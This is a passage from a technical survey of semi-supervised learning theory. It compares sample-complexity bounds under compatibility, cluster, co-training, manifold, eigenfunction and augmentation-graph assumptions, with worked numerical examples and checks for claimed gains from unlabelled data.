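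For $\alpha=1/\sqrt{32cn}$, any method that uses $n$ labels to tell the two cases apart is wrong with probability at least 1/4 in one of them. A wrong choice adds excess risk proportional to $\alpha$, so the excess risk is at least of order $1/\sqrt n$. Both cases have the same input distribution, so knowing it exactly doesn't help to tell them apart.

Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, obtain a similar limit without noise in the labels. Their bound for a class of VC dimension $d$ follows from a simple construction. Choose $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Give $d-1$ of them probability $1/n$ each and the last one the rest, and choose the labels by coin toss. A rare input is missing from the labelled sample with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which is close to $1/e$ for large $n$. If it is missing, the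 learner has to guess its label and is wrong half of the time. The expected risk is therefore at least

$$\frac{d-1}{2en}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big).$$

Unlabelled data may show the learner that a rare input exists, but not how to label it. The bound applies both to new inputs and to a random set of given inputs. When the collection is fixed and only the choice of labelled items is random, the lower bound is $(d-1)/(16n)$ for $n\le m$. In the worst case, the archive's 9,500 undated letters are therefore about as hard to date as letters not yet found.

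Hanneke's 2015 algorithm, which ignores unlabelled data, has an expected risk of order $d/n$ on new inputs, the same rate as the lower bound. For $d=11$ and $n=500$, however, the lower bound is 0.4%, while the upper bound that Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz quote for ordinary minimisation of the training error is 45%. These bounds are too far apart to rule out a large constant-factor gain from unlabelled data. The lower bound also assumes the worst input distribution, so it does not limit the gain on a more favourable one.

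### Two kinds of email

Göpfert and colleagues use a problem with two possible inputs to show how much depends on the choice of allowed distributions. In this problem, every email is either short or long. The more common kind makes up $1/2+a$ of all email and is spam with probability $1/2+b$, while the other kind is spam with probability $1/2-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive. The best filter marks the more common kind as spam and the other kind as legitimate. The learner knows all this, but not which kind is more common.

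The table gives the worst-case excess risk for four sets of allowed distributions. The second row requires $a\ge1/(8\sqrt n)$, whereas the paper requires $a\ge1/\sqrt n$. The paper's condition excludes the two distributions used in its lower-bound proof, but the proof works with the weaker condition.

| Allowed distributions | Labelled-only learning | With $m$ unlabelled inputs | With $P(X)$ known |
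|---|---|---|---|
| All positive $a$ and $b$ | order $1/\sqrt n$ | order $1/\sqrt n$, whatever $m$ is | 0 |
| Only $a\ge1/(8\sqrt n)$, a set that grows with $n$ | order $1/\sqrt n$ | at most $e^{-n/32}$ for $m=n^2$ | 0 |
| Only $a\ge c$ for a fixed $c<1/4$ | at least $\tfrac c2e^{-32c^2n}$ | at most $e^{-2c^2(n+m)}$ | 0 |
| Only $a=b$ | order $1/\sqrt n$ | at most $0.61/\sqrt{n+m}$ | 0 |

A paper that compared only the second and last columns would report an enormous gain in every row, but no finite unlabelled sample achieves the gain in the first row. Whatever $m$ is, the allowed distributions include one with $a=1/(8\sqrt{n+m})$, for which even all the inputs together do not reliably show which kind of email is more common. If $b=1/(8\sqrt n)$ as well, the labels do not reliably resolve this either. The learner then picks the wrong filter with probability at least 1/4 in one of the two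 possible cases. That mistake adds $2b$ to the risk, so the excess risk is at least $1/(16\sqrt n)$.

For any one distribution in the first row, $a$ is fixed, and the probability of misjudging which kind of email is more common is at most $e^{-2a^2(n+m)}$, which shrinks quickly as unlabelled emails accumulate. The minimax rate stays at $1/\sqrt n$ because the worst $a$ changes with the sample sizes. A user who has good reason to believe that $a$ is not tiny can still benefit from unlabelled data.

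In the third row, both learners converge exponentially fast, since the labelled emails also show which kind is more common. The semi-supervised learner is faster only because it has more emails to count.

The last row meets Göpfert and colleagues' definition without any lower limit on $a$. When $a$ is small, the more common kind is harder to identify, but a mistake also adds less excess risk, because $b$ is equally small. With 1,000 labels and a million unlabelled emails, the semi-supervised excess risk is at most 0.0006, while labelled-only learning cannot guarantee less than 0.002. The semi-supervised learner uses no labels to achieve this, because the assumptions already state that the more common kind is the spam.

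Labels become necessary again if half of the inputs come from this problem and the other half from an unrelated realisable problem, whose rate is $1/n$ with or without unlabelled data. The slower half determines the overall rate, so labelled-only learning has a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Semi-supervised learning has a rate of $1/n$ once $m\ge n^2$, and increasing $m$ further does not improve it. Unlabelled data can therefore improve the rate from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$, though Göpfert and colleagues call their examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

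Less artificial assumptions, such as the cluster assumption, also connect labels to inputs, but they need the same scrutiny. Göpfert and colleagues observe that Rigollet's analysis gives an upper bound for the semi-supervised method but no matching lower bound for learning from labelled data alone.

### Labelled-only learners that compete with known inputs

An alternative to measuring the advantage of knowing $P(X)$ is to try to build a labelled-only learner that does almost as well without it. Darnstädt and Simon (2011) proved that such a learner exists for most input distributions, where "most" is defined by a weighting of the distributions fixed in advance. The questionnaires show that "most" cannot be replaced by "all".

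Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, trace the failure to input distributions that a learner can't tell apart from a finite sample. Consider 10,000 inputs and a class in which every hypothesis gives the same label to all but 100 of them. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner can look at one label and predict it everywhere, with an expected error of about 2%. But if the true distribution puts most of its weight on the 100 exceptions, that rule may do very badly. To confirm that the inputs are roughly equally likely, the learner needs on the order of 100 unlabelled inputs, the square root of 10,000, because it detects an uneven distribution by seeing inputs repeat.

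A less demanding benchmark requires the labelled-only learner to compete only with errors that a sound certifier can confirm. A certifier is a function that takes $n$ unlabelled inputs and returns an estimate of a learner's error. It is sound if, for every allowed input distribution, the estimate is on average at least as high as the learner's error.

In the realisable case with no restriction on the inputs, this is possible for every hypothesis class. The one-inclusion-graph learner, a classical method that uses only labelled data, minimises the worst-case error in predicting each example's label from the others. Given $e\,n^2/\eta$ labels, its error is at most $e$ times the certified error for $n$ labels, plus $\eta$. The proof uses the birthday problem to show that a sample of $n$ inputs from $P(X)$ looks almost the same as a sample from a fixed list of several times $n^2$ inputs, because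 repeats are rare in both. A sound certificate must therefore also hold for the list, and a learner with labels for most of the list can match it.

If a learner with 100 labels has a certified error of 2%, the theorem guarantees that a labelled-only learner with 544,000 labels has an error of about 10% (for $\eta=0.05$). Dughmi and Pour also prove that, in general, no labelled-only learner can succeed with substantially fewer than order $n^2$ labels. Their certifier receives only as many inputs as the learner has labels, so the benchmark does not reflect the benefit of a large unlabelled sample. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why labelled-only learners fall behind than for deciding whether to collect unlabelled data.

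### Checking a claimed gain

These results suggest four checks for any theorem or paper that claims an advantage for semi-supervised learning.

1. Find out whether the learner knows $P(X)$ or has $m$ inputs. If $m$ is finite, it should depend only on $n$, and not on a property of the unknown distribution such as the length of the questionnaire. For a labelled-only rate of $n^{-\alpha}$, a claim of a faster rate with $m=20n$ must be wrong.
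2. Fix the set of allowed distributions and let $n$ grow. If the set has to change to preserve the advantage, the theorem describes a range of sample sizes in which unlabelled data help. That may be exactly what a user needs, but it isn't a faster rate.
3. Separate rates from constants. Kääriäinen's factor of two could halve a labelling budget and still fail the definition of Göpfert and colleagues. Conversely, a faster rate may pay off only at sample sizes that nobody will reach.
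4. Look for a lower bound on labelled-only learning under the same assumptions, with the same loss and the same target risk. The labelled-only learner must also be free to use whatever the semi-supervised learner assumes.

Aminian and colleagues' convergence claim passes the first check, since their $m$ is finite and independent of the distribution. It fails the fourth, because they compare their rate with an upper bound for a learner without a labelling model. If a labelled-only learner were given a model accurate enough for that rate, it could use the model to classify every input directly, and its excess risk over all predictors would be close to zero without any labels or unlabelled inputs.

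## Assumptions that tie labels to the input distribution

Without an assumption linking the input distribution to the labels, even exact knowledge of $P(X)$ usually reduces the number of labels needed by no more than a constant factor. If we assume that only some labellings are plausible for a given input distribution, unlabelled inputs can rule out some of the implausible ones. Such assumptions range from vague preferences about where a decision boundary should run to complete models of how the data arise, and the stronger ones give much better bounds when they are true.

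### Compatibility

Balcan and Blum (2010), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, let the user write the assumption as a score. The score $\chi(h,x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well hypothesis $h$ suits input $x$, without using the label. The unlabelled error rate is

$$R_{\text{unl}}(h)=1-\mathbb{E}\,\chi(h,X).$$

For example, a user may believe that few emails lie near the boundary between spam and other email. The score is 1 for emails further than a set distance from the boundary of $h$ and 0 for the rest, and $R_{\text{unl}}(h)$ is the share of emails near the boundary. The overall score has to be an average over inputs so that a sample can estimate it. The width of the widest empty strip around the boundary would not qualify, because a small sample can't distinguish an empty strip from an almost empty one.

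Suppose that the class contains a hypothesis with zero risk and that its unlabelled error rate is also zero. Let $H_\varepsilon$ be the set of hypotheses with $R_{\text{unl}}(h)\le\varepsilon$. Then a learner reaches a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$m=\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\frac2\delta\Big),\qquad n=\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\ln|H_\varepsilon|+\ln\frac2\delta\Big).$$

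The proof uses the argument for the realisable case twice. The probability that a hypothesis outside $H_\varepsilon$ shows no violation on $m$ unlabelled inputs is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so with probability at least $1-\delta/2$ the unlabelled sample eliminates all such hypotheses. The labels only have to eliminate the high-risk hypotheses in $H_\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$ and $2^{20}$ hypotheses, of which $2^5$ are in $H_\varepsilon$, the semi-supervised bound requires about 143 labels and 351 unlabelled inputs. The labelled-only bound requires 337 labels.

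How far the class shrinks depends on $P(X)$. Suppose a filter marks an email as spam if it contains any word from a list, and the user assumes that no email mixes listed and unlisted words. The learner can link any two words that occur in the same email. Linked words are either all on the list or all off it, so with $k$ separate groups of words only $2^k$ lists remain. If 1,000 words form 10 groups, about 212 labels are enough. If every email consists of a single word, the assumption still holds but rules out no lists. There are then 1,000 groups, and the learner needs about 13,900 labels, as many as without the assumption.

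It is also fragile, since a single email that mixes the two kinds of word merges two groups that should stay separate. Balcan and Blum therefore allow the true hypothesis to have an unlabelled error rate $t>0$. Among the hypotheses that fit all the labels, the learner picks the one with the lowest estimated unlabelled error rate. The labelled sample then has to cover all hypotheses with a rate up to $t+2\varepsilon$, and the number of unlabelled examples, $m$, grows to $\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}(\ln|H|+\ln\frac4\delta)$, about 14,600 in the numerical example. For the word lists, finding the best hypothesis in this case is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

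Ben-David and colleagues object that a wrong assumption can leave the learner with only bad hypotheses. Some hypothesis in $H$ may differ from every compatible one on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. If that hypothesis is the true one, a learner restricted to compatible hypotheses has a risk above $\varepsilon$ however many labels it receives.

This is a good reason not to discard incompatible hypotheses permanently. Balcan and Blum describe a safeguard for the realisable case. The learner ranks all the hypotheses in two lists, one ordered by compatibility on the unlabelled sample and the other in an order fixed in advance. It then takes hypotheses alternately from the two lists and chooses the first that fits every label. Combining the lists at most doubles the position of the true hypothesis, which requires at most $\ln2/\varepsilon$ extra labels, or 14 in the example. The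 learner can also use the position of the chosen hypothesis to check whether it has enough labels for the guarantee.

If no hypothesis has zero risk, the learner has to weigh labelled errors against incompatibility. Many methods minimise the training error plus a constant times the unlabelled error rate, but this can fail for every choice of the constant. Suppose one hypothesis has an unlabelled error rate of 0 and a risk of 0.5, and a second has an unlabelled error rate of 0.5 and a risk of 0.1. All the others have an unlabelled error rate of 0.6, and some of them fit the labels perfectly by chance. The second hypothesis is the sensible choice, but it beats the first only if the constant is at most 0.8, and it beats the chance fits only if the constant is at least 1. Balcan and Blum instead add a penalty that depends on how many different labellings of the sample the equally compatible hypotheses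 can produce.

### Covers built from the inputs

The number of hypotheses overstates the difficulty of learning when many of them make almost the same predictions. A set of hypotheses is an $\varepsilon$-cover of a class if every member of the class disagrees with some hypothesis in the set on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so a learner can build a cover from the unlabelled sample and use the labels only to choose a hypothesis from it. If the compatible hypotheses have an $\varepsilon$-cover of size $p$, Balcan and Blum show that on the order of $\ln(p/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels are enough for a risk of at most $6\varepsilon$ in the realisable case.

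Covers can be much smaller than the VC dimension suggests. If the inputs form two well-separated round clusters, infinitely many lines avoid both clusters, but they label the data in only four ways.

A cover also prevents one kind of overfitting. Suppose 10,000 emails form two groups of 5,000, one of them spam. Links join all pairs within each group and 5% of the pairs between groups. Labellings score better when they cut fewer links. A learner given 100 labels could mark only the labelled spam as spam. This fits all the labels and cuts fewer links than the true labelling, but it is wrong on almost half the emails.

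Every labelling that cuts so few links is close to one of four: the true one, its opposite, "all spam" or "no spam". The bad labelling is close to "no spam", which the labelled spam rules out. A learner choosing among these four can identify the right one from six random labels with probability 97%, because it fails only if all six come from the same group.

### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell's co-training (1998) scores a pair of classifiers by how often they agree. For web pages, one classifier uses the page's text and the other uses the text of links to the page. The unlabelled error rate is the share of pages on which they disagree.

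Agreement is a weak requirement, since two classifiers that label every email as spam agree perfectly. It becomes very restrictive if the two parts of an input are independent given the input's label. Suppose half of all email is spam, and the same classifier is applied to each part separately. If it labels a fraction $a$ of spam correctly from either part, its two outputs differ on a fraction $2a(1-a)$ of spam. For the overall disagreement rate to be at most 1%, $a$ must be below about 1% or above about 99%. The same limits apply to the fraction of legitimate email it labels correctly.

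As in the example with linked emails, only four kinds of classifier remain: almost always right, almost always wrong, almost always "spam" and almost never "spam". We can use unlabelled data to rule out the last two, whose answers are nearly constant. That leaves a classifier and its opposite, and a single label is enough to pick the right one with probability about 99%. In general, Balcan and Blum need on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\ln(1/\tau)$ labels, where $\tau\le\varepsilon/4$ is the disagreement rate that the unlabelled sample can exclude. For linear classifiers, they also give an efficient algorithm that starts from random guesses and needs one label.

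They warn that both results require the true classifier to be fully compatible. A user who only hopes this is true needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ more labels to check the result, which removes most of the saving. Independence is also unlikely to hold in practice. For example, an email about watches probably mentions them in both its subject line and its text, whether or not it is spam.

Sridharan and Kakade (2008), whose result Mey and Loog describe, replace independence with a condition on mutual information. Given either part of the input, the other part may add at most $\epsilon_{\text{info}}$ nats of information about the label. If the loss is at most 1, the average risk of the two classifiers exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{info}}}$, plus a sampling term and a term for the limits of the hypothesis classes. An $\epsilon_{\text{info}}$ of 0.01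 nats adds 0.1 to the bound, and the square-root term, like the mismatch penalty, does not shrink with more data.

### Clusters

Compatibility restricts the hypotheses but does not limit label noise. Mey and Loog note that the rate therefore remains $1/\sqrt n$ in general. Even if the boundary must run between two clusters, deciding which cluster to label spam takes many labels when the probability of spam is close to 1/2 in each. Faster rates also need an assumption about $P(Y\mid X)$.

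Castelli and Cover (1995) assume that each class has its own input density, $f_0$ or $f_1$, and that no other mixture in the model family gives the same $P(X)$. Unlimited unlabelled data then reveal both densities and the share $\eta$ of class 1, and the labels only have to show which density belongs to which class. The excess risk over all predictors is at most about

$$\Big(2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\int\sqrt{f_0(x)f_1(x)}\,dx\Big)^n,$$

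ignoring lower-order terms in the exponent. The integral measures the overlap and is 1 if the densities coincide. For two equally common classes with normal densities whose means are two standard deviations apart, the expression in brackets is 0.61. Ten labels therefore reduce the bound to about 0.007.

The result fails if the model family is wrong, as the pregnancy example showed. Balcan and Blum consider the assumption too strong for most real tasks because it leaves only one natural way to divide the data. A collection of documents may divide by language as well as by topic, and the unlabelled documents do not show which division the user wants.

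Rigollet (2007) does not need a parametric family. Clusters are the connected parts of the region where the input density exceeds some level, after the removal of thin bridges. The assumption is that the most probable label is the same throughout each cluster. If the learner knows the clusters $C_i$ and takes a majority vote of the labels in each, its expected excess risk on them is at most

$$2\sum_i\delta_i\,e^{-n\delta_i^2/2},\qquad \delta_i=\int_{C_i}|2P(Y=1\mid x)-1|\,dP(x).$$

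With two equally large clusters in which 90% of inputs have the majority label, $\delta_i=0.4$ and 44 labels bring the bound below 0.05. If only 60% have the majority label, it takes 416 labels. For a given $n$, the bound is largest when $\delta_i=1/\sqrt n$, where each cluster contributes $1.2/\sqrt n$. The bound therefore decays exponentially in $n$ for any fixed distribution with clear majorities, but the guarantee over all distributions is still of order $1/\sqrt n$.

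The learner has to estimate the clusters from the unlabelled sample, and the resulting error falls only as a power of $m$. Mey and Loog point out that $m$ must therefore grow exponentially with $n$ to preserve the exponential decay.

### When the boundary is not where the data are thin

Many methods use a simpler version of the cluster assumption and place the boundary where the input density is lowest. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can fail even when each class forms a single cluster. If the two classes have normal densities with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 1, where the combined density is highest. A low-density method moves the threshold away from 1, although the Castelli–Cover bound for the same classes shrinks by 39% with each additional label.

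In their second example, the classes have means 0 and 4 and standard deviations 1 and 2. The density has a clear minimum between the means, but the best threshold is elsewhere. They report an error of about 0.21 for a threshold at the minimum and 0.17 for the best threshold. These figures match the sums of the error rates in the two classes. Each class makes up half of the data, so the overall error rates are half as large, about 10.7% and 8.5%. The threshold at the minimum makes about a quarter more mistakes than the best one. In a third example, with triangular densities, it makes twice as many mistakes as the best one.

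The error arises because the class with the larger spread extends further towards the other class, so the minimum lies too far on the wider class's side. More unlabelled data make the estimate of the minimum more precise but don't bring the minimum closer to the best threshold. A learner that minimises the training error on labelled data alone would eventually find the best threshold.

They also argue that Rigollet's assumption can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about $d$, here the number of input dimensions. With $k$ clusters and arbitrarily noisy labels, even a learner who knows $P(X)$ needs on the order of $(k+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ labels. A learner with only labelled data can consider all partitions that assign each input to the nearest of $k$ centres. This class has a VC dimension of order $kd$, so $(kd+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ labels are enough,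 up to a constant.

This argument works for clusters that such a partition can separate. It fails for two interlocking crescents, because the boundary between two centres is a straight line, which cuts through both crescents. Rigollet's assumption allows crescents, so the upper bound doesn't cover every case. A reduction by a factor of $d$ can still be large. For images with 1,000 pixels, it could mean 10 labels instead of 10,000.

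### How far apart the clusters have to be

Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, assume that the regression target is smooth within each component of $P(X)$ but may jump between components, which can be separate or overlap. Their semi-supervised learner has an advantage when the components are separated by about $m^{-1/d}$ to $n^{-1/d}$.

These limits are the resolutions of the two samples. If $m$ unlabelled points are spread over a unit cube in $d$ dimensions, each occupies a volume of about $1/m$, so neighbouring points are about $m^{-1/d}$ apart. A gap between clusters that is narrower than this can't be distinguished from the ordinary spacing between points. The $n$ labelled inputs are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so they are enough to detect any wider gap. If the gap's width is between the two limits, only the unlabelled sample shows where one cluster ends and the next begins.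 The same limits apply when clusters overlap, because the density is higher in the overlap and the unlabelled sample shows where it changes.

In this range, a learner using only labelled data cannot tell where the target jumps within a strip about $n^{-1/d}$ wide around the gap. Its squared error there is of constant size, so its excess risk is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$. A learner that knows the components can average within each and reaches $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $\alpha$ is roughly the number of derivatives the target has. For $d=2$, $\alpha=2$ and $n=100$, the two rates are 0.10 and 0.046, ignoring constants.

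The unlabelled sample must be very large to guarantee this improvement. The semi-supervised bound in Mey and Loog's account contains an extra term of order $n\,m^{-1/d}$, ignoring logarithms. In the example, this term falls to 0.046 only when $m$ reaches about 4.6 million. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs the term is 1, although the theory suggests that that many are already enough to detect gaps wider than 0.01.

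High dimensions also narrow the range in relative terms. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled inputs, the range is 0.01 to 0.1 in two dimensions but 0.40 to 0.63 in ten. In ten dimensions, making the upper limit twice the lower one requires 1,024 unlabelled inputs for each labelled one. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why unlabelled data help than for deciding how many to collect, unless the inputs have a simpler structure than their number of features suggests.

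### Manifolds and smoothness

Inputs may lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, photographs of a rotating cup may each have a million pixels but lie close to a curve, since only the angle varies. "The manifold assumption" can mean only that the inputs lie near such a surface, or also that the labels vary smoothly along it.

Lafferty and Wasserman (2007) show that the first version alone does not improve the minimax rate for regression. Bickel and Li (2007) had found a method that predicts from nearby labelled examples alone and adapts to the surface without prior knowledge of it. On a surface of dimension $k$, the number of examples within distance $r$ grows like $r^k$ whether or not the surface is known, so the rate depends on $k$ and not on the number of pixels. As long as the target is smooth in the surrounding space, knowing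 where the surface lies does not improve the rate.

Knowing the surface can help when two points are close in space but far apart along the surface. On a tightly wound spiral, for example, the nearest labelled example may lie on the next turn and have a very different label. Mey and Loog report that Lafferty and Wasserman obtain faster rates once they assume smoothness along the surface.

Niyogi (2013) gives an extreme example. The inputs lie on an unknown closed curve in the plane, and one continuous half of the curve has label 1 while the other half has label −1. A learner who knows the curve only has to find the two points where the label changes, so the hypothesis class has VC dimension 2. But for any finite set of points with any labels, some curve passes through all the positive points and then through all the negative ones. The class for a learner who doesn't know the curve therefore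 has infinite VC dimension, and no learner that uses only labelled data has a guarantee that holds for all curves.

These results are compatible because Niyogi's curves can wind arbitrarily tightly. If there were a fixed limit on how tightly they wind, enough labelled points would trace any of them, and Mey and Loog note that the advantage would then disappear. No fixed number of unlabelled points is enough for every curve either, just as no fixed number was enough for questionnaires of every length.

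Azizyan and colleagues (2013) let the data decide how much to rely on the assumption. They measure the length of a path by

$$\int e^{-\alpha p(x)}\,dt,$$

where $p$ is a smoothed estimate of the input density, so paths through dense regions count as shorter. Where $\alpha p=2$, a path has only 14% of its ordinary length. The prediction for an input is a weighted average of the labels nearest to it in this sense. Setting $\alpha=0$ restores ordinary distance and hence labelled-only learning.

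In ten dimensions, for data concentrated near a curve, their bound for the semi-supervised learner is of order $n^{-2/3}$, while no learner that uses only labelled data can do better than order $n^{-2/9}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ labels and constants left out, these rates are 0.01 and 0.22. The distributions in this comparison become more concentrated as $n$ grows, so the result describes a range of sample sizes, not a faster rate for a fixed problem.

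For a practitioner, choosing $\alpha$ on a labelled validation set is the more useful part. If the candidates include 0, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times that of the better choice, plus a term of order $\ln n/n$. This limits the harm from a false assumption, though the constant is above 1 and the validation set uses up labels.

### Eigenfunctions and noisy inputs

Ji, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *A Simple Algorithm for Semi-supervised Learning with Improved Generalization Error Bound*, use the unlabelled data to build features. They start from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. A kernel and an input distribution together define a sequence of functions of the input, called eigenfunctions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures its importance. For two distant clusters, one of the leading eigenfunctions typically separates them. The algorithm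 has two steps:

1. Estimate the first $s$ eigenfunctions from all $n+m$ inputs.
2. Use the $n$ labels to fit a linear combination of them.

The link assumption is that a few leading eigenfunctions can describe the target. Ji and colleagues assume that the $k$-th eigenvalue falls at least as fast as $k^{-p}$ with $p>2$, that the eigenfunctions are bounded, and that the kernel's function space contains a predictor with a small squared error $\varepsilon^2$. Given enough data and a clear gap between the $s$-th eigenvalue and the next, the learned predictor's error is of order $\varepsilon^2$. They conclude that this improves on the labelled-only minimax rate, $n^{-p/(p+1)}$, if $p>1+\sqrt2$.

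That comparison is doubtful. The labelled-only rate is for noisy labels, whereas the theorem assumes that each label is an exact function of the input, which makes learning easier for both kinds of learner. The theorem also requires more labels than any of the experiments used. Its condition on $n$ contains the factor $64\ln^2(2N^3)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. For the largest dataset, which has fewer than 10,000 examples, this factor alone is about 50,000.

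The experiments give better support for the method, at least on one dataset. The table shows test errors, and the labelled-only column gives the error of the better of two methods. Laplacian regularisation is an older semi-supervised method that favours predictions that vary smoothly along a graph of the data.

| Dataset and share of labelled data | Labelled-only | Laplacian regularisation | Eigenfunctions |
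|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature by location, 2% | 8.69 | 6.78 | 3.52 |
| Temperature by location, 9% | 6.29 | 5.42 | 2.35 |
| Wine quality, 2% | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.612 |
| Wine quality, 9% | 0.592 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Insurance, 2% | 0.0546 | 0.0550 | 0.0544 |
| Insurance, 9% | 0.0550 | 0.0543 | 0.0517 |

Temperature varies smoothly over the earth's surface, so the large gain on the temperature data fits the assumption. The gain on the insurance data with 2% of the labels is well within the variation between runs.

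Kim and Kim (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Noisy Proxy Covariates*, extend the method to inputs that are noisy stand-ins for the variables that matter, such as the features that a pretrained network computes from an image. If eigenvalues fall like $k^{-q}$, their bound on the excess risk within the kernel's function space is of order

$$s^{-q}+\frac{1}{r^2}\Big(\frac{1}{n+m}+c\Big)+\frac sn+\xi,$$

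where $r$ is the gap after the $s$-th eigenvalue, $c$ measures the noise in the inputs and $\xi$ is the weight of a penalty on large coefficients. The first term is the error from leaving out the remaining eigenfunctions. The second comes from estimating the eigenfunctions, and the third from estimating their coefficients with $n$ labels.

More unlabelled inputs reduce $1/(n+m)$ but not $c$, so the input noise sets a floor, as wrong pseudo-labels do. If the inputs are accurate and numerous enough, the best $s$ gives a rate of $n^{-q/(q+1)}$. For $q=3$ and regularly spaced eigenvalues, reaching this rate with 100 labels would take well over 300,000 inputs in total.

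The same formula with $m=0$ gives a much slower rate, $n^{-3/11}$ instead of $n^{-3/4}$ in this example. But $n^{-q/(q+1)}$ is also the labelled-only minimax rate that Ji and colleagues quote for clean inputs. The unlabelled data therefore compensate for a weakness in this two-step method or its analysis, and the theorem does not show that using them beats the best labelled-only learner. Kim and Kim say they do not claim the slower rate is intrinsic. They report consistent gains over labelled-only and semi-supervised baselines in experiments, especially with few labels.

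The theory also covers problems in which each input is a whole distribution. For example, an analyst may want to predict a district's average spending from its distribution of incomes, but have only a sample of residents from each district. The noise $c$ falls as these samples grow, so surveying more residents per district can help more than adding districts.

### Graphs from data augmentation

For images, a user can state which inputs should share a label by choosing augmentations, such as crops and changes of colour. Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, joins two images by a link whose weight reflects how likely they are to arise as altered versions of the same original. The learner minimises the labelled loss plus a penalty for different predictions on linked images. Its expected error on the given unlabelled images is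 at most

$$\frac Cn+R_{\text{DA}},$$

where $R_{\text{DA}}$ is proportional to the total weight of links between images with different labels, if all images have similar total link weight. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so allowing such rotations would raise $R_{\text{DA}}$ for digits.

The proof uses stability. Removing one labelled image changes the prediction for it by at most a constant times $1/n$, so the error on an image without a label is close to the error on an image with one. The $1/n$ rate also requires the graph to split into $q$ parts of similar size, each with a single label when $R_{\text{DA}}=0$. The constant $C$ is then proportional to $q$. If some parts are much smaller than others, the rate can slow to $\sqrt{q/n}$.

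Oberman presents $1/n$ as an improvement on the labelled-only rate of $1/\sqrt n$. However, if every part has a single label, the labels contain no noise along the graph, and in the realisable case labelled-only learning also has a rate of $1/n$. The graph can still reduce the constant, perhaps greatly, from the VC dimension of a large network to the number of parts.

The bound is pessimistic for perfectly pure parts. If there are ten equal parts and the learner copies each label to the whole part, it makes mistakes only in parts without a label. With 50 random labels, those parts contain on average 0.5% of the images, whereas $q/n$ is 20%. The assumption of pure parts resembles expansion, which ruled out isolated groups of mistakes in self-training, and it fails for the same reason if a small part contains no labelled image.

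A user can estimate $R_{\text{DA}}$ from a small labelled sample and use it to compare augmentations before collecting more labels. The estimate is better for ranking augmentations than for predicting the final error. In Oberman's experiment with artificial data, the training loss levelled off at a value that grew with the weight of the misleading links, but the classification error kept falling as labels were added.

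### Several objectives

Unlabelled data can also help without any assumption tying labels to the input distribution when one model must handle several tasks. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (Wegel, So and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find a model that makes a good compromise between $K$ tasks, each with its own distribution. Simple hypothesis classes may be enough for the separate tasks, while a good compromise may need a much larger class.

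Suppose two hospitals share a model that predicts the probability of a disease, and they weight their squared errors equally. A certain symptom occurs in 3% of patients at the first hospital and 1% at the second. If the best separate predictions for patients with the symptom are 0.8 at the first hospital and 0.4 at the second, the best shared prediction is $\tfrac34\cdot0.8+\tfrac14\cdot0.4=0.7$. Unlabelled patient records show how common the symptom is at each hospital, and so how much weight each hospital's prediction should get, even if they carry no information about the disease itself.

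This works for Bregman losses, which include squared error and log-loss. For these losses, a prediction's excess risk depends only on its distance from the best prediction. Wegel and colleagues first train a separate model for each task on labelled data, then fit the shared model to pseudo-labels from the separate models. For an error of $\varepsilon$, they need on the order of $Kd_H/\varepsilon^4$ labels and $Kd_G/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled inputs, where $d_H$ and $d_G$ are the VC dimensions of the simple classes and the large class, respectively.

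The labelled-only bound is of order $Kd_G/\varepsilon^2$, so the new bound requires fewer labels only if $d_G/d_H$ exceeds about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the large class must be about 100 times as complex as the simple ones. A second theorem gives better rates for compromises that minimise a weighted average of the excess risks, under stronger conditions on the losses and classes.

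There is no such saving with the 0–1 loss. Suppose patients who look the same are equally common at both hospitals, but have the disease with probability 0.9 at one and 0.2 at the other. The best separate predictions are "ill" and "healthy", and the best shared prediction is "ill". If the second probability is 0.05 instead, the best separate predictions stay the same, but the best shared prediction becomes "healthy". The learner therefore has to estimate the probabilities themselves, which takes labels. Wegel and colleagues prove that in the worst case the learner still needs on the order of $Kd_G/\varepsilon^2$ labels, even if it knows every input distribution and the best classifier for each task.

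## How many unlabelled examples replace one labelled example

Thomas Cover asked this question decades ago. In *The Complexity of Learning from a Mixture of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples*, Ratsaby and Venkatesh (1994) gave an early answer for two normally distributed classes in $d$ dimensions. When the learner knows the form of the classes and has $m$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled examples, the error of their algorithm falls roughly as $d^{3/5}m^{-1/5}+e^{-cn}$, with $c$ constant. Each additional label divides the second term by a constant, but dividing the first term by a constant requires multiplying $m$ by a constant. They therefore concluded that the same reduction in error takes exponentially more unlabelled examples than labelled ones.

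That answer applies to one algorithm. In *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023) work out the best that any learner can do in a simple case, where far fewer unlabelled examples are needed to replace one labelled example.

### Three learners and two clusters

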